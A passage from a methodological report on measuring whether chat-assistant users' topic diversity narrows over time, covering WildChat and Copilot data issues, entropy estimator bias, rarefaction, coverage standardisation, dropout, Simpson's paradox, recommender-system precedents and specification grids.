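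Counting two people as one user, or one person as two, can look like narrowing. Suppose two people share an IP address. One asks about programming and statistics and the other about cooking and health, all equally often, so the address has 4 effective topics. If one of them moves out, the number falls to 2, though neither person has changed. The number also falls to 2 if one person asks about all four subjects from home and later asks about the two work-related ones from an office, because their later history is split between two addresses, each counted as a user with 2 topics.

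Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks from WildChat by excluding IP addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each, so most have too few to study change over time.

The limit of 161 conversations probably removes some offices and scripts, but it also removes real people with long histories. Karnam and colleagues' heavy WildChat users averaged 418 conversations. The most active WildChat users in one study may therefore be missing from another, making results for this group harder to compare.

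### Automated prompts

Some people used WildChat's free access to run scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations in WildChat-4.8M, the largest version of the dataset, began with a repeated template. The most common, used in 200,698 conversations, was an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Other templates were used to request synthetic training data or to check whether a text was a job advertisement.

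Automated prompts left in the data can make a person seem to have suddenly narrowed to one topic. Suppose someone has 20 conversations in each of two windows, spread evenly over five topics, and in the second window also runs a script that sends 180 texts for translation. Translation now makes up 90% of the conversations, and the effective number of topics falls from 5 to 1.6. Yet the person still discusses all five original topics, and the plain count of topics has risen from 5 to 6. If the script had run in the first window and then stopped, the person would have appeared to broaden.

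The two published filters both look for conversations that start with the same text.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Hicke and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shared opening | 75 characters | 500 characters |
| Number of conversations that share it | More than 75 others | At least 100 in total |
| Conversations matched | 97,809, about 12% of WildChat-1M | 39% of WildChat-4.8M |

The second filter is stricter about what counts as a template, even though it matched a larger share. Any 100 conversations with the same first 500 characters also have the same first 75, so on the same data the 75-character filter would remove everything the 500-character filter removes, and usually more. The shares differ because the filters were applied to different datasets. Nine of the ten most common templates in WildChat-4.8M came in bursts after September 2024, which is later than the period WildChat-1M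 covers.

The two filters make different mistakes. A script might use 200 characters of fixed instructions followed by a different product name each time. The 75-character filter would catch it, but the 500-character filter would miss it because the product name falls within the first 500 characters. But 75 characters is only about a dozen words, so the shorter filter is more likely to remove people who happen to start with the same popular prompt. Both filters miss a script that follows "Translate into Russian:" with a new text each time.

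A long template doesn't prove that a script sent the message. The second most common template, with 145,547 conversations, asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It is the only one of the top ten that didn't come in the late bursts, and some people may have pasted it in by hand. Removing those conversations would remove evidence of a real interest.

Hicke and Tomlinson left the templates in for their main analysis and used only conversations from before September 2024. They report that filtering out the templates had no significant effect on their WildChat trends. In Qiu and colleagues' pooled GPT-3.5 data, however, removing templated messages turned a fall in lineage diversity into a rise. The results may differ because Hicke and Tomlinson counted distinct subjects for each user, so a thousand copies of one prompt add at most one subject to a user's count, while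 in pooled data every copy adds weight to the same few concepts.

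## Time windows and the amount of data in them

The window determines how much time each entropy value covers and how many conversations go into it. Either can create a trend in the entropy values of someone whose interests haven't changed.

### Four kinds of window

| Window | Question it suits | What can distort the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar month or quarter | Did people's range change around some event, such as the release of a new model? | The number of conversations varies, and so does the group of people present |
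| Fixed number of conversations | Does each new batch of conversations cover fewer topics than the one before? | A busy person fills a window in days, a quiet one in months |
| Fraction of each person's history | Do people end with a narrower range than they started with? | A quarter of a history can last a day or half a year |
| Everything so far | How many topics has the person ever tried? | The window keeps growing, and old conversations can outweigh new ones |

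Windows with a fixed number of conversations hold the amount of data constant but can cover different lengths of time. Suppose someone works on a different project each week and asks only about that project. At 5 conversations a week, a window of 25 conversations covers five projects. If the person later has 25 conversations a week, each window covers one project, and the effective number of topics per window falls from 5 to 1, while the number per calendar month stays the same.

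The effective number of topics in a cumulative window can rise while a person narrows. If someone has 100 conversations spread evenly over five topics and then 20 on a sixth, the effective number for the whole history rises from 5 to 6, although the latest 20 conversations cover only one topic.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* shows how much recent and cumulative measures can differ for the same people. The researchers followed the opening requests of 2,032 long-term WildChat users. As people had more sessions, each new request became more similar to those in the last one, three or five sessions. But the total number of different kinds of request rose almost linearly, by about 65 per 100 sessions.

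The distance from each request to the most similar earlier request in the person's entire history also fell, but it would fall even for someone who chose requests at random, because a longer history offers more chances of a close match.

### How window length changes the trend

Suppose a person has ten conversations a week, all on one topic, and moves to a new topic each week. The table compares this habit with two others the person might have a year later.

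| Habit | Effective topics, weekly windows | Effective topics, quarterly windows |
|---|---|---|
| Early: a new topic every week | 1 | 13 |
| Later, case A: a new topic every month | 1 | 3 |
| Later, case B: the same three topics every week | 3 | 3 |

In case A, entropy is zero in every weekly window, so weekly windows show no change, but quarterly windows show a fall from 13 effective topics to about 3. In case B, the person's range of topics broadens when measured in weekly windows but narrows when measured in quarterly ones.

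The difference between the two columns comes from how much the topics change from week to week. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures this. It is zero if all the windows have the same topic shares, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of windows, if no two windows share a topic. As *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) notes, it can be written in terms of entropies. For W windows with equal weight,

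H(all windows combined) = (1/W) Σ H(window w) + JSD.

The entropy of the quarter equals the average entropy of its weeks plus the divergence between them. Early on, the sum in nats is 2.565 = 0 + 2.565. In case A it is about 1.099 = 0 + 1.099, so the whole fall comes from slower turnover of topics. In case B it is 1.099 = 1.099 + 0, because every week is the same. If the weeks contain different numbers of conversations, the identity still holds when each week is weighted by its share of the conversations.

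The divergence can't be negative, so a long window never has lower entropy than the weighted average of the shorter windows inside it. Values from monthly and quarterly windows therefore aren't comparable. A study needs the longer window to measure whether people return to fewer subjects over a season and the shorter one to measure how varied a typical week is. It can address both questions by reporting the average weekly entropy and the divergence separately.

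The divergence between a person's first and last windows also detects a complete change of subjects, which topic entropy can miss. The divergence is then ln 2, the maximum for two windows. Hicke and Tomlinson used this measure to show that WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of high-activity Copilot users (a divergence of 0.19) than to that of low-activity ones (0.28).

### Why small windows look narrow

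Random variation in topic shares lowers measured entropy on average, and this variation is largest in small windows. If each of a person's conversations is equally likely to be about either of two topics, a window of two conversations has an entropy of 0 half the time and the true value of 0.693 nats the other half, for an average of 0.347.

As with a sample of human labels, the average shortfall of the plug-in estimate with K topics and n conversations is approximately

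(K − 1) / 2n.

For someone who uses 10 topics equally, the formula gives an entropy shortfall of 0.045 nats with 100 conversations per window and 0.18 nats with 25. The measured effective number of topics would fall from 9.6 to 8.4 even if the person's interests stayed the same. The exact average entropies correspond to 9.6 and 8.2 topics, so the formula slightly understates the shortfall with 25 conversations.

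With many topics and few conversations, the formula greatly overestimates the shortfall. For 200 equally used topics and 20 conversations, it predicts a shortfall of 4.98 nats, which would leave 1.4 effective topics. The actual shortfall is 2.37 nats, which leaves 18.7. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), the plug-in estimate is reliable for every distribution only if observations greatly outnumber categories. A researcher who adds topics whenever more conversations become available may therefore never eliminate the error.

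A long tail of rare topics also increases the number of conversations needed to reduce the bias. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) studied this for word frequencies. If the share of the i-th most common topic is proportional to i^(−1.5), the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes eight times as many conversations instead of twice as many. This is more likely to matter for free-text labels than for a list of 30 domains.

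Small windows also exaggerate how much a person's topics change. If someone keeps discussing the same 10 topics equally often, the true divergence between two windows is zero. With 25 conversations in each window, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.1 nats, because it underestimates the entropy of each window more than that of the two combined.

### Unequal data in the Bing Copilot study

Counts of distinct topics depend even more on the amount of data. Someone who picks each conversation's topic at random from 30 equally likely ones will cover an average of 14.8 topics in 20 conversations, but 12.0 in 15. A 25% drop in conversations produces a 19% drop in distinct topics.

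This matters for Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that people brought 10–30% fewer distinct intents and domains to Bing Copilot in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. The quarters have about the same number of active days, but the paper doesn't describe equalising the number of conversations in them. In the example with 30 equally likely topics, a drop from 20 conversations to 12 or 13 would produce a 30% fall in distinct topics even if interests stayed the same. Real users favour some subjects over others, so these figures are only a guide.

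Active days don't always divide evenly by four either. Someone with five active days has two in one quarter and one in each of the others. If the extra day always goes to the first quarter, that quarter will tend to have more conversations and therefore more topics. The paper doesn't say where extra days go. They would make little difference to someone with 50 active days, whose quarters would have 12 or 13 days each, but the fall also appeared among the most active users. On WildChat, the same division showed a rise among low- and middle-activity users, so it doesn't always produce a fall.

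The Copilot result is therefore good evidence that people discussed fewer subjects per quarter, but weaker evidence that they chose from a narrower range. Sampling the same number of conversations from each person's first and last quarters would show how much of the fall remains.

### Corrected estimators

The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected shortfall back to the plug-in estimate. The researcher doesn't know how many topics the person uses, so the correction uses m, the number observed in the window:

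H(Miller–Madow) = H(plug-in) + (m − 1) / 2n.

The Chao–Shen estimator tries to account for topics that are missing from the window. It has three steps.

1. Count the topics that occur exactly once, f₁, and estimate the window's coverage as C = 1 − f₁/n. Coverage is the share of the person's conversations, over the long run, that would fall under topics already seen in the window.
2. Multiply each observed share p̂ᵢ by C, which leaves room for unseen topics.
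3. Compute each topic's entropy term and divide it by the chance that the topic would appear in the window at all, so that rare topics also stand in for the ones the window missed.

The full formula is

H(Chao–Shen) = −Σ C p̂ᵢ ln(C p̂ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C p̂ᵢ)ⁿ).

A typical window from the person with 10 equally used topics might have 25 conversations divided 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with one topic missing. Miller–Madow adds (9 − 1)/50 = 0.16 nats. Two topics occur once, so Chao–Shen estimates the coverage as 1 − 2/25 = 92%. The true coverage is 90%, because the missing topic accounts for a tenth of the person's conversations. A topic seen once has an estimated 61% chance of appearing in such a window, so Chao–Shen multiplies its term in the entropy sum by 1.6.

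| Estimate | Entropy, nats | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2.079 | 8.0 |
| Miller–Madow | 2.239 | 9.4 |
| Chao–Shen | 2.253 | 9.5 |
| True value | 2.303 | 10.0 |

The Miller–Madow correction removes most of the false narrowing. Across many such windows, the average corrected entropy corresponds to 9.6 effective topics in windows of 25 conversations and 10.0 in windows of 100.

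Miller–Madow does much worse when a window misses most of a person's topics. Hausser and Strimmer (2008) compared nine estimators in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, using simulated data with 1,000 categories and 10 to 10,000 observations. The plug-in estimate and Miller–Madow did worst in three of four scenarios. The three best were Chao–Shen, a Bayesian method and the paper's own James-Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares towards equality.

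No correction works best for everyone. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists. Pinchas, Ben-Gal and Painsky (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, tested 21 estimators and found that their performance depended heavily on how evenly the observations were spread. So when a person's chats shift from an even spread of topics to one dominant topic, the estimator's error can change along with the true entropy.

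Chao–Shen also depends on the number of topics that occur once, and many of these may be labelling errors. If every topic in a window occurs once, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula gives no usable answer. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, show how much false rare categories can inflate the result of a related correction. In a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, 8,025 categories occurred once, but they estimated that the true number was 2,831. Using this estimate in place of the observed count lowered the corrected effective number of categories from 53,835 to 9,081. Their method relies on how many categories occur two, three and four times, and a window with 20 conversations has too few such topics to use it.

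### Subsampling to the same size

Ecologists often use rarefaction, which reduces all samples to the same size, instead of estimating true diversity. The same method can be applied to chat histories.

1. Find the smallest number of conversations in any window under comparison.
2. Draw that many conversations at random from each window, without replacement.
3. Compute the entropy of each draw.
4. Repeat the draws many times and average the entropies for each window.

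Repeating the draw keeps a single unusual one from determining the result. *Sampling Design and Sample Processing Affect Soil Biodiversity Assessments*, for instance, averages 1,000 draws.

For the person with 10 equally used topics, reducing the window of 100 conversations to 25 lowers its average from 9.6 effective topics to 8.2. This matches the average for the window that had 25 to begin with, so the false trend disappears. Both values are still below 10, but the change between windows matters more than the level when measuring narrowing.

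Rarefaction draws conversations at random from the whole period, while a window with a fixed number of conversations takes consecutive ones. If someone works on one project a week, 25 random conversations from a quarter will touch on many projects, but 25 consecutive ones may all be about the same project.

Sampling the same number of conversations from each window, called rarefaction, removes the effect of having more data in one window, but the sample still misses more topics in windows where the person uses more of them. If someone goes from 40 equally used topics to 10, the true effective number of topics falls by a factor of 4. With 20 conversations from each window, the measured number falls from 14.8 to 7.7, a factor of only 1.9. Rarefaction can therefore hide much of a real narrowing. It also discards data, and a single nearly empty month can reduce the sample from every other month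 to a handful of conversations. Excluding windows below a minimum size avoids such small samples, but it also removes the periods when people used the assistant least.

### Comparing windows at equal coverage

The alternative is to reduce every window to the same coverage. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* illustrates coverage with a community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of individuals and 100 rare species make up the rest. A sample with one individual of each common species contains only 3 of the 103 species, but its coverage is 95% because those three species make up 95% of individuals in the community. Coverage is easier to estimate than the number of missing species because very rare species hardly affect it.

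The researcher estimates each window's coverage, takes the lowest, and shrinks the other windows until their coverage matches. In the example of someone who goes from 40 topics to 10, it takes 20 conversations to cover about 88% of the later window's distribution and 83 to cover the same share of the earlier window's.

| Comparison | Effective topics, early | Effective topics, late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
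| True values | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 conversations in each window | 14.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 88% coverage in each window | 30.6 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Comparing the windows at equal coverage gives almost exactly the right size for the change, but it requires more than four times as many conversations from the early window. If the early window has only 20 conversations, the researcher has to reduce the later window to the same, much lower coverage, which makes the result noisier. Labelling errors are also a problem, because each false topic that occurs once makes the estimated coverage too low.

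Comparing samples at equal size or at equal coverage can lead to different conclusions about whether anything has changed. Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, simulated a community of up to 100 mostly rare species whose total abundance fell over time. Both the observed number of species and the number at equal coverage declined, but at equal sample size, 85% of the 1,000 simulations showed no statistically significant trend.

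Shimadzu concludes that equal-size comparisons reflect only changes in species' shares, while equal-coverage comparisons also reflect changes in total abundance. But if coverage were known exactly, the expected result at equal coverage would depend only on the shares. So someone who only chats less shouldn't appear to narrow at equal coverage, except through errors in estimating coverage. A researcher with enough data can run both comparisons, and if they disagree, that is a reason to look at what happened to the rare topics.

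Giving every window the same amount of data would also remove the need for a control for sample size, such as the linear control in the lock-in study.

### Newcomers with different habits

Even if every person's entropy is measured perfectly, the average can change over time because the people included in it change. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) reports an example from the discussion site Reddit, where the average comment length fell by 14% between 2008 and 2014. Among people who joined in 2008, it rose by 16%, and those who joined in each other year from 2007 to 2013 also wrote longer comments by the end than in their first year. The overall average fell because newcomers wrote shorter comments and there were more of them every year.

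This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses within each group. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes several cases in online behaviour and recommends testing for it routinely.

Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar effect on Bing Copilot, though without a general reversal. Over six months, the share of conversations that were simple information lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But low-activity users showed no significant change in their mix of intents over their own histories, and the changes among more active users were usually much smaller than those in the population. People learning to use the assistant for more demanding work may therefore explain only part of the population's shift.

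To find the source of the population trends, the researchers grouped people who were active on only one to four days by when they had started. These people had little time to change their habits. Those who started later already behaved as the population trends would suggest, so most of the change came from new users. Pooling topics across Copilot users would have made the arrival of these new users look like a change in existing ones.

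The fall in distinct domains doesn't have this problem, because newcomers can't create a difference within one person's history.

Newcomers may have contributed to the rising diversity in the InVivoGPT data, but it is unclear how much. Karnam and colleagues plotted diversity by calendar time over 34 months, or about 1,030 days, while participants' histories spanned 714 days on average, so many participants can't have been present throughout. If people who joined later had wider interests from the start, the average would rise even if nobody's interests broadened. Repeating the analysis with only the participants active in both 2023 and 2025 would test this.

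### What dropout does to the last window

Users leaving a study can shift its average as much as users joining it. Suppose a study starts with 100 people who each have 2 effective topics and 100 who each have 8. Averaging their entropies gives an effective number of 4.0. By the last window, 80 people from the first group have left, and everyone who remains has the same number of effective topics as before. The effective number is now 6.3, so the remaining users appear to have broadened.

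On Reddit, average posts per active user rose with time since joining because people who posted less tended to leave sooner. Barbosa and colleagues grouped people by how long they stayed and found that those who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning, rather than increasing their posting over time. Average comment length fell because people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner. The direction of the bias depends on who leaves, so a researcher can't assume that dropout always makes users look broader.

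At each session number, the request study on WildChat averages only people who had at least that many sessions. The median long-term user had 14 sessions, so fewer than half of these users contribute to the average at session 20. To check whether this dropout affected the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with each person's sessions in random order, which keeps the same people at every session number. If dropout had caused the growing similarity between neighbouring requests, the same growth would have appeared in the shuffled sessions, but it hardly did.

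Dropout also affects the last window of each individual history. If someone stops using an assistant on the fifth of the month, their last monthly window has only five days of conversations, and its entropy will probably be low for lack of data. Removing incomplete months solves this, but people may also use an assistant less and less before they quit. When windows are fractions of a history, the last one includes any such decline for people who left, but ordinary use for people who were still active when the data ended. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that their end date was arbitrary, so the last quarter of some people's recorded history may have come early in their actual use of Copilot.

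Comparing the same people in both windows keeps the group constant, but the result applies only to those who stayed. The last window is missing people who quit after finding only one use for the assistant, as well as people who switched entirely to another assistant. Comparing the early windows of people who left with those of people who stayed at least shows whether the two groups differed from the start.

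## Robustness checks and reporting

A fall in entropy doesn't show what caused it, even when a study follows the same people throughout and gives every window the same amount of data. The fall may also depend on one arbitrary choice of method. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or news articles, have dealt with both problems for years.

### Comparison groups

Nguyen (2014) describes a study of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get suggestions for others. The researchers described each film by tags about its content and measured how similar the films were in each part of a person's history. They left out each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens picked those films to learn about new users. They also left out the next three months, when people may have been rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings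 into blocks of ten and compared the beginning of each history with the end.

The films that people rated became more alike over time, both among people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks and among people who had never taken any. The group that never took recommendations narrowed more. Researchers who studied only the people who took recommendations could easily have blamed the recommendations for the narrowing.

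People sorted themselves into these groups, so the study doesn't prove that recommendations protect variety. Those who followed recommendations may already have been more curious. In simulations, *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* also found that recommendations reduced the narrowing of individuals, but they made different people's choices more alike.

Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, studied 1,037 new users of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's online service. Average entropy over clusters of articles fell from 0.718 in ten days of June 2017 to 0.619 in ten days of July, and they suspected that the ranking of recommended articles contributed. But the study had no comparison group, and new users of any news site may look around at first and then settle down. Entropy also rose for 355 people (34%), which the average doesn't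 show.

To attribute narrowing to an assistant's memory, a study would need a comparison group of similar people who used the assistant without memory over the same months. If entropy falls by 0.2 nats in both groups, memory probably isn't the cause.

Some effects change how much people differ from each other rather than how varied each person's choices are. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, simulated users who choose items from genres arranged along a line. They measured the variance of each user's genres, averaged over users (intra-user diversity), and the variance of the users' average genres (inter-user diversity). If all users consume the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of all users' items pooled together. Recommendations based on past consumption lowered inter-user diversity but had no significant effect on intra-user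 diversity. A researcher who looked only at the pooled items would have seen variety fall, even though the typical user's range had barely changed.

Averages can also hide differences between users. Someone who watches only films in the middle of the line and someone who alternates between its two ends have the same average genre, although they watch none of the same films. Topic shares don't have this problem, because they don't place topics along a line.

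### A randomized test of AI search

Random assignment gives the best comparison group. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment that the Washington Post ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. All searched the same article archive. The control group got an ordinary list of results, and the treatment group got the list and an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

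The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics with BERTopic and gave each AI answer the average topic shares of the articles it cited. When both opened articles and displayed answers are counted, readers averaged 4.58 effective topics in the control group and 5.55 in the AI group. The study covers news reading and compares groups instead of tracking a trend, but it has the advantage of a control group, which shows what readers did in the same weeks without AI answers.

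Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Analysis | Difference in effective topics per reader |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 58 topics | +0.97 |
| Two randomly chosen articles or answers per reader | +0.96 |
| Topic model refitted with another random seed, 72 topics | +0.32 |
| Only content that both models could label, 58 topics | +0.36 |
| Only content that both models could label, 72 topics | +0.47 |
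| Opened articles only | Not statistically significant |

Changing the random seed cut the difference by two-thirds. The first model assigned topics to 77.0% of the answers and the second to 71.8%. But when both models covered the same articles and answers and combined cited articles in the same way, their results were close, so most of the drop seems to come from which content received topics and how the researchers combined cited articles, rather than from where the topic boundaries fell.

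The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the result, because an answer counts as one item but can blend the topics of five articles. Two articles with one topic each can't give a reader more than 2 effective topics, while two answers that each cite five such articles can give up to 10. Choosing two items per reader doesn't remove this advantage. Lee and colleagues also estimated topics from the text of the answers, and readers' consumption still looked less concentrated, though the size of the difference changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI answers showed people more topics, but weak evidence that people chose a wider range of articles.

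The analysis of individual readers also required at least two articles or answers per person. Only 30% of the control group qualified, compared with 61% of the AI group, because displayed answers counted towards the minimum, so the two groups being compared were no longer random. Studies of chat histories face the same risk if they include only people with a minimum number of conversations, since a new feature can change who reaches that number.

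### When measures of diversity disagree

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured musical range with embeddings based on which songs appear together in playlists. For each listener, they averaged the embeddings of all the songs played, which gives a centre, and then took the average cosine similarity between each song and this centre:

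GS = (1/n) Σ cos(sⱼ, μ),

where n is the number of plays, sⱼ is the embedding of the song in play j and μ is the centre. The score is 1 for someone who always plays the same song, and it falls as the songs spread out. Someone who divides their plays equally between two songs with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.95. If the two songs have a similarity of 0, the score is 0.71.

When all embeddings have the same length, this score equals √(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's quadratic entropy with cosine distances. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as average pairwise distance.

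Across listeners, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with the entropy of genres and −0.60 with a Gini coefficient of genres. The correlation with entropy is negative because a high score means a narrow range. A Gini coefficient usually rises as people divide their listening more unequally, which should make its correlation with the score positive, so Anderson and colleagues probably used a version that rises with variety. They conclude that their results would probably be similar with either alternative. That conclusion is reasonable for comparisons between people, but these correlations don't show that the measures agree about change over time.

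Suppose one person's topic entropy rises from 1.0 to 1.1 nats while the average distance between their conversations falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Another person's entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.1 nats while their average distance falls from 0.50 to 0.48. The second person has the wider range on both measures in both periods, but both people broadened by entropy and narrowed by distance. The AbemaTV viewers' entropy and distance also moved in opposite directions.

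Scores from a single month can also be noisy. In the Spotify study, listeners' scores in two consecutive months had a correlation of 0.72, and the researchers attribute the month-to-month differences partly to noise. The correlation was still 0.56 after a year. The study's main dataset had roughly 700 plays per listener in four weeks, while the InVivoGPT participants had about 19 conversations per month, so their monthly values are probably much noisier.

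For these comparisons over time, Anderson and colleagues ranked listeners against others who had played a similar number of songs. This removes the effect of activity, but it would also hide any narrowing that everyone shared. If every listener's range shrank in the same proportion, all the ranks would stay the same.

The Spotify comparison is between two kinds of listening by the same people, whose own choices were almost always more varied than the music that algorithms chose for them. The MovieLens comparison is between two groups' trends, so the two results need not conflict, though they may seem to. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* describes this as a general problem, in which researchers turn the question of whether recommendations cause filter bubbles into different tests, so their findings are not comparable.

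Recent papers on recommender systems describe similar disagreements:

- *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) finds several distinct concepts behind the single term "popularity bias", each with its own measures. One concept is about how unequally a system exposes items. Another is about whether recommendations match the popularity of what a person usually chooses.
- *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) reports that when Mironov and Prokhorenkova wrote down the properties a good diversity measure should have, the known measures didn't have them all.
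- *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) separates measures of variety from measures of whether readers get what a democracy needs, such as alternative voices.

It is also unclear how well the measures match what people perceive. *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021) notes that researchers still debate whether diversity measures benefit users, and that user studies are rarer than tests on stored data because they are harder to run. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), the standard measure of a list's variety does not depend on the order of the items, but an eye-tracking study found that organizing the same kind of list differently made it seem more diverse.

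A researcher could show people summaries of two windows of chat history and ask which covers a wider range of subjects. If the answers rarely match the entropy values, the topics are probably too coarse, too fine or wrong. Kong and colleagues ran a related check on 200 pairs of stretches from their machine conversations. Two language models, which were not given the measured distances, rated how similar the stretches in each pair were in meaning and topic.

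### Running a grid of specifications

An early study of web browsing gives a modest example of what a grid can do. In *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) used entropy to compare the websites that people reached from search engines and from social media. Because entropy depended on the number of clicks, they sampled 50,000 clicks per month from each source. They repeated the analysis with two definitions of a website, one of which counted sections such as Yahoo's sports and finance pages separately. They also tried the Gini coefficient in place of entropy. In every analysis, social media led to a narrower range of sites than search engines did.

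A grid does this for every combination of choices. The table shows a grid for chat histories, with 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 specifications.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Topic representation | Fixed taxonomy; clusters of embeddings; labels written by a language model |
| Granularity | About 10, 30, 100 or 400 topics |
| Unit | Thread; stretch on one subject |
| Window | Three calendar months; 50 units; a quarter of each person's history |
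| Estimator | Plug-in; Chao–Shen |

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the options before looking at any trend, and leave out those that nobody would defend, such as clustering each period separately.
2. For each specification, calculate every person's change from the first window to the last, then the average change and its confidence interval.
3. Plot all 144 averages from lowest to highest, and mark which options produced each one.
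4. For each choice, compare the results between its options while keeping everything else the same.

A grid of four specifications is enough to show how this works. The table shows the change in entropy, in nats, for the person whose 40 early conversations cover 2 subjects with 10 subtopics each and whose 40 late ones cover 5 subjects with 2 subtopics each.

| Granularity | Plug-in | Miller–Madow |
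|---|---|---|
| Broad subjects | +0.916 | +0.954 |
| Subtopics | −0.693 | −0.818 |

Switching from subjects to subtopics reverses the result, while switching estimators changes it by at most 0.125 nats. A researcher who saw this would put more effort into justifying the topic granularity than the estimator.

### Does a grid mix good specifications with bad ones?

One objection to a grid is that it gives poor specifications as much weight as good ones. The average of the four results above is +0.09 nats, which suggests slight broadening, but no specification gives that result and it isn't a meaningful measure of the person. Researchers can also influence the average by adding options. If a grid included three kinds of broad topic list and one kind of subtopic list, most of its results would show broadening.

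The researcher picks a main specification that fits the research question and records it before calculating any trend. For example, a study of whether people stop using an assistant for whole areas of life could use 30 subjects, stretches of conversation on one subject, and three-month windows. The researcher takes the answer from that specification, not from the most common result in the grid, and uses the grid to show which choices the answer depends on.

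Suppose the main result is a fall of 0.15 nats that disappears whenever the unit is a thread. The researcher then knows to check whether people's habits of opening threads changed. A reader who thinks threads are the better unit can also see the result for that unit.

All 144 results in the grid come from the same people and can share the same bias, so agreement among them is not proof either. For example, if people have fewer conversations in their last calendar window, plug-in entropy will tend to fall there whatever the topics are.

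### A sweep of 60 runs

Kong and colleagues ran a well-designed sweep over the number of topics in their study of conversations between language models. For each of five models, they ran three 1,000-round conversations in which three copies of the model talked to one another without a set subject. They cut each conversation into stretches of ten rounds and fitted one LDA topic model to all 1,500 stretches, so that early and late stretches were measured against the same set of topics.

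With 20 topics, the average effective number of topics per stretch fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, a drop of about 31%. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics, using ten random seeds for each. Entropy fell in all 60 runs, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Late stretches were slightly shorter on average (3,693 words or word-like units after filtering, compared with 4,022), but entropy still fell after the researchers controlled for length.

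The sweep is strong evidence that neither the number of topics nor the choice of random seed produced the narrowing. But all 60 runs used LDA on the same 15 conversations, with the same ten-round units, early and late periods, and entropy formula, so they can't show whether free-text labels or longer units would have given the same result.

Outside the sweep, the researchers also measured narrowing with embeddings. They drew equal amounts of text from the first and last third of each conversation and computed the Vendi score, divided by the number of pieces. It fell from 0.716 in the first third to 0.696 in the last. The topic result also fell, but by a much larger percentage. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

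The sweep includes no human conversations. In a separate comparison based on embeddings, Kong and colleagues matched models' conversations with six Reddit discussions. Variety within the human discussions rose slightly over time (by 0.025 on the same scale), while it fell for all four models (by 0.006 to 0.023). This suggests that long discussions don't always narrow. But many people contribute to a Reddit discussion, so the comparison is weak evidence about one person's history with an assistant.

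Another experiment in the study shows how much the result can depend on the starting window. The researchers trained a model to produce more varied conversations and measured how far it moved from its starting point. When rounds 1–10 were the starting point, it moved 0.403 farther than the untrained model. With rounds 11–20, the difference was only 0.094 and no longer statistically significant, because most of the movement had happened at the very beginning.

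When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the trained model had degenerated into repetitive, often nonsensical text. Separate runs repeated different nonsense, so the measured diversity between runs rose. Reading a few conversations from each window can reveal such problems even when every metric looks good.

### Shuffling the order of conversations

A shuffle test shows how much change the method would find in a history with no time trend. The researcher puts each person's conversations in random order, keeping their topic labels and the window sizes the same. After many shuffles, the researcher compares the change measured in the real history with the changes measured in the shuffled ones.

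Comparing a history with shuffled versions of it exposes trends that come from unequal window sizes. For example, the measured number of topics for the person with 10 equally used topics fell from 9.6 to 8.2 only because the late window held 25 conversations instead of 100. The shuffled histories have the same window sizes, so they show about the same fall on average, and the real fall is not unusual by comparison.

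Shuffling individual conversations can make chance changes look like real trends, because people often have many conversations in a row about the same topic. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks. The conversations are all about travel in weeks 2 and 4 and all about programming in the other weeks. Topic entropy is 0.693 nats across the first four weeks and 0 across the last four.

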